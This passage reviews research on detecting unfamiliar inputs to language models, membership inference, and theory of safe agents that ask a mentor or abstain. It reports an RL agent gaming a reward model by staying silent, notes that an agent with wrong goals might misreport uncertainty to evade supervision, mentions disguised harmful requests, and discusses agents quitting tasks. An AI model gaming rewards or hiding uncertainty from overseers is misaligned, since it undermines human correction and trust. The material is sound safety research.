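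Another approach measures distances between embeddings, the lists of features a model computes for a text. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) applied this approach to a pretrained model without fine-tuning it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this method had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for separating the newsgroup messages from each of three other collections. These are far shifts, in which topic, length and style all change.

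### Keeping the individual tokens

A language model computes a separate embedding for every token, and many detectors average these embeddings, which can hide an anomaly. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and familiar texts contain tokens with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text contains tokens with embeddings (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so comparing averages cannot distinguish them.

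Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replace the plain average with several weighted ones. Their method learns a set of directions w from familiar texts. For each direction, it gives more weight to tokens that point the same way:

pool(Z, w) = Σ_s a_s z_s, where a_s = exp(β w · z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w · z_t)

Z is the text's list of token embeddings z_s, and β controls how uneven the weights are. The novelty score compares the text with the tokens of all the familiar texts taken together, Z_all:

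novelty = Σ_w (w · pool(Z, w) − w · pool(Z_all, w))²

If w = (1, 1) and β = 1 in the example, w · z is 2 for one token of the familiar text and −2 for the other. The first token gets 98% of the weight, so w · pool is 1.93. It is also 1.93 for Z_all, so the novelty is 0. For the unfamiliar text, w · z is 0 for both tokens, so w · pool is 0 and the novelty is 1.93², or about 3.7. With β = 0 and enough directions, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

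The main test used PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. Hofmann and colleagues recount an earlier finding that such a model, when given an article from CNN, often produced only "All images are copyrighted". They fitted AP-OOD to 100,000 familiar texts and no unfamiliar ones. These are the shares of unfamiliar texts that each score missed at a 5% false alarm rate:

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of the summary | Mahalanobis, average embedding | Deep SVDD | AP-OOD |
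|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 78% | 92% | 74% | 13% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 79% | 64% | 36% | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 48% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Casual chats | 47% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Average | 63% | 40% | 28% | 5% |

Detecting that the news articles were novel is impressive because they resemble BBC articles far more than chats do. Perplexity did poorly partly because an article has many acceptable summaries, so a low probability for one of them is weak evidence that the article is novel.

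Detecting unfamiliar texts was much harder in English-to-French translation. Across eight collections, AP-OOD missed an average of 70% of them, compared with 77% for perplexity, the best of the earlier scores. AP-OOD missed 26% of texts about information technology but 94% of news articles from 2014. Those articles come from the same series of translation competitions as the training data, so whether they should count as unfamiliar is debatable. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that results on a few collections may not indicate how well a detector handles other inputs.

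### Modelling acceptable prompts

The owner of a language model can also define "familiar" without knowing the training data, by collecting prompts that people should be able to send. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections and treated departures from them as possible threats. The name refers to the typical set described earlier. Their detector, T3, works as follows:

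1. Three pretrained models each compute an embedding of the prompt.
2. T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to contain its *k* nearest safe neighbours. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.
3. It draws a ball around the new prompt, reaching its *k* nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. It records whether any safe prompts fall inside, and what share of them do.
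4. A model fitted to these numbers for safe prompts turns the 12 results into a novelty score.

Because of the third step, the same prompt could get a different score in a different test batch.

The next table gives false alarm rates with the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful texts, so it measures the opposite error from the AP-OOD table. The T3 column covers one of T3's two versions, and the last column gives the lowest rate among the other detectors tested.

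| Harmful texts | T3 | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 87.6% | 73.8% |

The OffensEval result is striking, but the comparison is flawed because the harmful texts are social media posts and the safe ones are instructions to an assistant. A detector that recognised only the style of a post would also do well, but it would flag a harmless post about football. BeaverTails and XSTest are closer in form to the safe prompts, and T3's AUROC on them was about 0.6.

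However, style cannot explain all of T3's results. T3 did well on AdvBench, which also consists of requests, and had an AUROC of 0.98 against an attack that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student. Although it learned only from English prompts, its AUROC for toxic prompts stayed at about 0.98 in 14 languages.

T3 and every other method tested did no better than chance on a collection of paired responses from Anthropic, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The preferred response in each pair counted as safe and the rejected one as harmful, but the two sometimes differed by a single word, and the "safe" responses also contained profanity. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on how carefully someone chooses the safe examples.

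### Whether a model reveals what it trained on

The most literal way to test whether a text is familiar to a model is to determine whether it was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and it also matters in copyright disputes and for checking whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it. If models responded distinctively to texts they were trained on, the lack of that response would suggest that a text was new.

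Language models usually respond only slightly differently to text they trained on and text they didn't. Duan and colleagues tried five methods of detecting training text on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUROC stayed below 0.6 for everything except computer code. They attribute this to the models training on an enormous amount of text, most of it about once, and to unseen documents sharing many phrases with seen ones. The methods also classified a training text as new when a few of its words changed. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because seen and unseen texts share phrases.

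Some earlier studies reported AUROCs of about 0.8, but they compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with later ones. A method could score well by detecting newer topics, much as T3 might detect the style of a post. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The best of 18 methods then had an average AUROC of 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42.

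Better methods help only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on different random halves of a dataset. This let them compare a model's loss on a text with the losses of other models that had or had not trained on it. The AUROC stayed below 0.7 when models went through their training data once. Repetition made a bigger difference, raising the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74 when a small model trained twice on half as much data.

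Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the same data in the same order, except for some inserted documents. To select these, they sorted candidates into 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The original model therefore serves as a control without the insertions.

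Training once on a previously unseen document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The increase varied so much between documents that a test for which documents had been inserted into the training data had an AUROC of only 0.77, even with the original model for comparison. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. Without a comparison model, AUROCs were within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

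arXiv papers that the researchers had held back also became more probable, by 0.042 in log-probability per token. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. Training on other arXiv papers therefore seems to have made a paper more familiar than training on the paper itself did.

Testing many documents together makes the evidence strong, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues could detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate. Repeated exposure also helps, and the test began to detect most papers individually when they were inserted somewhere between four and eight times.

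These results partly support the broad-training argument. A new arXiv paper is much like the old ones to a model that has read many of them, so text outside the training set is not necessarily unfamiliar. But the experiments measure how well models predict more text of the same kinds, not how they act when given a new tool or a new rule to follow.

### Narrow uses and general assistants

There is fairly good evidence that a model with a narrow use can be protected by detecting unfamiliar inputs, because its owner can sample the familiar ones. AP-OOD needed BBC articles but no list of the other texts that might arrive. T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with as few as 1,000 safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly every method could separate mathematics problems from topics such as cooking. A firm that runs a tax assistant can therefore expect to detect a request for a recipe.

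The firm should expect less help from the detector with a question about a tax rule that changed last week, because the question may look like thousands of earlier ones and only the right answer is new. The firm also has to update its sample as customers' habits change, or the detector will flag ordinary questions.

A general assistant has no comparable sample. Last month's conversations would show what is common, but people use such assistants partly for unusual requests. On OR-Bench, which is designed to measure needless refusals of harmless prompts, T3's two versions had false alarm rates of 22% and 25%. A sample of approved prompts can still help enforce a policy about acceptable use. A high score then means that a prompt differs from what the owner approved, though the model may be able to answer it. There is more direct evidence for using chat models' probabilities to predict wrong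 answers, at least on multiple-choice questions.

Some of what a general assistant does may still be narrow enough to sample. An assistant that can send payments might write about anything, but a bank can compare each payment's amount, recipient and time with those of earlier payments.

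## Whether recognising the unfamiliar can replace known bounds

When a detector flags an unusual payment, an AI assistant still has to choose whether to send it, ask a person or refuse. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes a limit on that harm. An agent that recognises unfamiliar situations might not need this assumption, because it could avoid acting alone whenever it cannot estimate the harm.

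### Why trial and error needs a limit on losses

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent will act 10,000 times, trying an unknown action once loses at most 1 unit of reward, an average of 0.0001 per step. But the agent might discover something better to do for the remaining steps.

This reasoning fails if losses have no limit. Suppose the agent has earned 1 on each of a million steps, and an untried action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong. If going wrong loses the agent more than a billion, the expected loss from one try exceeds everything the agent has earned. After another million successes, the same would be true of a loss of more than two billion. No number of successes with other actions can rule out such a loss, unless some assumption connects those actions to the untried one.

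Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove a version of this argument in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their agent has a policy that works on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either commits by following that policy or abstains and receives 0. In the proof, committing earns 1 − L × (distance from the familiar), where L is a constant. If the average distance of the inputs is infinite, any algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret.

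The average can be infinite even when most inputs are close. For example, if the chance that an input lies further away than r is 1/r for every r above 1, half of the inputs lie within a distance of 2, but the rare distant ones make the average infinite. Waiting a fixed number of steps before committing, or committing with a fixed probability, doesn't help if the agent ignores how unfamiliar the input is.

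Even a known range of rewards is not enough if mistakes are permanent. Plaut gives the example of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent with no other information can only guess. Each step's reward has a known limit, but the total reward lost through a wrong guess grows the longer the agent runs.

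### Asking a mentor

An agent can recognise that something is new without knowing what to do about it. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase on one. The robot cannot tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or harmless. A person could tell it, so that it would not have to break the vase to find out.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can work under certain assumptions. An agent receives T inputs, one at a time. For each, it either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe on input *x*, so the product of the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm, and the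 model includes no measure of its severity. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

Regret in this setting is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows. A small average risk is not enough, because a 0.1% risk per step leaves about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 steps.

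The main assumption is local generalisation. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then for any two inputs *x* and *x′*,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

In other words, copying the mentor's answer from a nearby input adds little risk, and the added risk grows at most in proportion to the distance. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks the mentor and uses the answer to improve a default policy.
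2. At other steps, the default policy proposes an action.
3. The agent finds the nearest input for which the mentor, when asked because of novelty, gave that same action as the answer.
4. If that input is further away than a threshold, or there isn't one, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose an agent controls a boiler whose pressure reading lies between 0 and 1. It can heat the boiler or release steam, and the mentor would release steam when the reading is above 0.6. The threshold is 0.1, and the table leaves out the random questions.

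| Step | Reading | Proposed action | Nearest question with that answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Heat | None | Asks, and the mentor heats |
| 2 | 0.36 | Heat | 0.06 away | Heats |
| 3 | 0.52 | Heat | 0.22 away | Asks, and the mentor heats |
| 4 | 0.58 | Release steam | None | Asks, and the mentor heats |
| 5 | 0.65 | Heat | 0.07 away | Heats, which is a mistake |

The mentor chose heating at 0.58, so with L = 0.1, the mistake at 0.65 adds at most 0.1 × 0.07, or 0.7 percentage points, to the chance of catastrophe. With this threshold, no mistake can add more than one percentage point.

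The rule also limits the number of questions. When the agent asks and its proposal matches the mentor's answer, the new reading must be more than 0.1 from every earlier question with that answer. Only ten such readings fit between 0 and 1, so each action can have at most ten of these questions. The question at 0.58 is only 0.06 from the previous one because the agent's proposal was wrong. The number of questions with wrong proposals depends on how many mistakes the default policy makes.

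A smaller threshold makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more questions, so the algorithm uses a smaller threshold when T is larger. With one input variable and T = 1 million steps, and with constants and logarithms left out, the theorem gives about 100 mistakes and a threshold of 0.0001. The total added chance of catastrophe is at most about 0.01 × L. The agent asks about 100,000 questions (10% of steps), most of them at random. With 10¹² steps, the bound on the added chance falls to about 0.0001 × L, and the agent asks on about 1% of steps.

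Local generalisation alone would not be enough. Suppose the readings fall into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section then doesn't help to identify the safe action in the next.

If the agent acts a million times but asks only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero is almost sure to cause a catastrophe if it runs for long enough.

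Their positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited flexibility. A rule that releases steam above some fixed pressure belongs to such a class. One version of the result requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs not to be too concentrated. Limited flexibility alone is not enough either, because without local generalisation a single mistake could be fatal.

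### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that never does anything useful can easily avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent.

Regret now compares the total reward of an agent and a mentor who start in the same state and then live with the consequences of their own actions. Some earlier work instead judged an agent only against the best it could do from wherever it had ended up, so an agent in Hell counted as performing perfectly, because all its actions there are equally bad.

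The same algorithm works in this setting. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so one mistake can reduce the total reward by at most about T. If the algorithm keeps the total chance of a mistake below δ, the expected loss is at most about T × δ. As T grows, δ and the average loss per step both approach zero, so the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor, who need not be perfect.

The agent does not need to know L or how far apart its inputs will be, although it asks more questions if the inputs are more spread out. The theorem does not require resets, but it still assumes a fixed range for rewards.

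The number of questions also depends strongly on *n*, the number of input variables. It grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the share of steps on which the agent asks falls only as 1/T^(1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, that share reaches 10% after 10^(2n+2) steps:

| Input variables | Steps until the agent asks on 10% of them | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 12 days |
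| 5 | 10¹² | 32,000 years |
| 10 | 10²² | 300 trillion years |

This is the same covering problem, but with questions instead of trials. The figures come from a worst-case guarantee, and an agent may need far fewer questions if its inputs stay in a small region or have a low effective dimension. Plaut and colleagues also expect better bounds for agents that start with recorded data, because the agent they studied learns everything from the mentor.

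### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut's main result is for an agent without a mentor. The agent either commits, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains, which always earns 0. It observes the reward from committing only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

The three main assumptions are that the existing policy earns a positive reward on one fully familiar input, located at the origin; that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs; and that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed source.

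These assumptions give a separate limit on losses at each distance. Since the reward is positive at the origin, it cannot be below −L × r at a distance of r. The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T, and divide it into small boxes.
2. Abstain on every input outside the ball's boxes.
3. Inside a box, commit and record the rewards.
4. Stop committing in that box once its average reward is negative by more than chance and variation within the box could explain.

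With T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, the radius is 13.8, so a single commitment loses at most about 14, which is small over a million steps, even though losses further out have no limit. However, the agent gives up any rewards outside the ball. If the chance of a distance above r is 1/r, as in the earlier example, about 7% of inputs lie outside, and the agent forgoes at most about 0.07 per step there. An incautious agent could have an infinite expected loss.

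Liaw and Plaut prove that average regret approaches zero for any fixed source of inputs, but the guarantee improves slowly. With one variable and constants left out, the part of the bound for inputs inside the ball is about 1.9 per step after a million steps. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most 1 per step, so the guarantee is useless at that point. This part of the bound falls below 0.1 only after several hundred billion steps. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the number of steps required grows quickly with more variables.

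Caution cannot help if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose all inputs lie at a distance of T from it, and the policy either earns 1 on each or loses about L × T on each. The agent has no safe way to find out which is true, because a single attempt could be disastrous. If it never tries, it could forgo a total reward of T.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs can therefore replace a known limit on losses if something else limits how fast losses grow with distance. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also takes that limit, L, as an input. If losses grow 1,000 times as fast as the designer believes, a commitment near the edge of the ball could lead to a loss of about 14,000 instead of 14.

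### The distance that the theorems assume

These algorithms all rely on a distance under which nearby inputs call for similar actions, and on an agent that can measure it perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and they describe creating one as a major open problem. The theorems show what an agent could do with such a detector, but not how to build it.

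Plaut and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable if the encoding is good enough. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a suitable encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant question, not the encoding itself.

Some distance will always satisfy the formula. For example, we could define any two different inputs as exactly 1 apart and set L = 1. But every new input would then be unfamiliar, and the agent would ask the mentor on every step. A useful distance has to be small when inputs differ in the many ways that don't matter and large when they differ in the few that do. Choosing such a distance requires much of the knowledge that the agent was supposed to get from the mentor.

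Earlier examples show that two situations can be close in distance but need different actions. A British road may look much like an American one, but it requires driving on the other side. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes few pixels but can change the right direction to run. Plaut also points out that near misses are a problem for the smoothness assumption. A car that passes another with a few centimetres to spare is in almost the same position as one that hits it, but only the collision does irreparable damage. A large enough L could allow for the difference, but the agent would then need a tiny threshold and would have to ask many more questions.

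Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors in effect measure similarity in a suitable space. Anomaly detectors performed poorly in CoinRun, which suggests that at least some of them do not measure such similarity.

### Telling language models that they may quit

A language model can sometimes recognise a risky situation by reading the instructions, without a novelty score. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark that simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. In each task, the user's request is harmless but leaves out something important.

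In one task, the user asked the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the standard instructions, the agent sent the money to the first address. When the instructions said it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. Stricter instructions told it to quit if, among other things, it could not rule out harm from any of its available actions or needed more information to act safely. With these instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

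Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The stricter instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that explicit instructions can overcome. These are some of the results for the stricter instructions:

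| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks on which it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The averages combine two different patterns. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful.

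The experiment is encouraging because anyone can easily add such instructions to an agent. But every task contained a gap that could lead to harm, so the results don't show how often an agent would quit ordinary tasks for no good reason. Plaut also notes that the experiment lacked a comparison with instructions that stress safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain the whole improvement. Finally, the Bitcoin agent could see both addresses in the note, and a model may do worse when nothing in the text suggests a problem.

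### Staying close to a predictive model

Developers also try to limit what a language model does in new situations by keeping it close to a model they trust more. They first train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty uses the KL divergence between the new policy π and the base policy β:

KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / β(a)).

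If the base model gives an action a probability of 0.001 and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If that probability is zero, the divergence is infinite. The penalty would therefore prevent actions that people never take if the base model also gave them zero probability.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that in novel situations, a good predictor of human behaviour has too little evidence to rule out actions a person would never take. Their theorem is about an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each explanation of how people act, there is another in which people act the same way until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Both explanations fit all the data from before the event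 equally well, so the predictor cannot use that data to tell which is right.

Suppose the second explanation takes 20 more bits to write as a program. The predictor then gives it at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the weight it gives the first. A policy can start to maximise reward after the event with a total KL divergence of at most about 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats, however long it continues. A limit on total divergence prevents this only if it is lower than that. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

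Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 20 for each conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model treated as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its KL budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more.

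With a budget of 10, the agent did much the same, though less reliably. That budget allows the agent to always produce a pattern that the base model would produce in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model judged the base model's teaching better than the budget-20 agent's in 89% of comparisons.

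This behaviour was unhelpful but not dangerous. The theorem is about a predictor that nobody can build, and it shows that the penalty can permit a bad policy but doesn't show that training will find one. Still, the experiment supports the concern that a predictor's uncertainty lets reinforcement learning amplify behaviour that people would rarely or never show.

The proposed remedy is to ask for help when plausible explanations disagree. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The lowest values are 0.5 and 0.4, so the imitator asks for help 10% of the time. In a less familiar situation, one explanation might give 0.9 and 0.1, and the other 0.1 and 0.9. The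 lowest values are then both 0.1, so it asks 80% of the time.

If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted people would. Requiring a system to stay close to the imitator is then at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to those people. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks might approximate it, but hesitate to rely on the approximation where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the explanation that matters.

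### Too many questions, slow answers and silent agents

An agent may ask more often than people can answer. If 1,000 agents each act once per second and ask on 1% of steps, people receive ten questions every second. Plaut argues that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but accepts that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. This is one reason to study agents that abstain.

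People may also answer too slowly. The theorems about mentors assume that help arrives before the agent has to act, but a car at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in the two seconds a person takes to respond. Plaut suggests that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, for instance by doing nothing. That works for a Bitcoin withdrawal, which can usually wait. It is less suitable for a car on a motorway or a surgical robot mid-operation, where stopping can cause irreparable harm. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee does not cover such cases, because it assumes that abstaining is always safe.

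An agent might also fail to report its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals would probably misreport it to avoid supervision, and does not propose asking for help as a way to catch such an agent. Plaut instead hopes to use asking for help during training, so that the agent remains unsure of its objective and has a reason to ask. An agent can also stay silent without intending to deceive. In CoinRun, the agent was about as sure of its actions when the coin had moved as when it had not. A separate detector would not depend on the agent's honesty, but it would still have to recognise the change before the agent did any damage.
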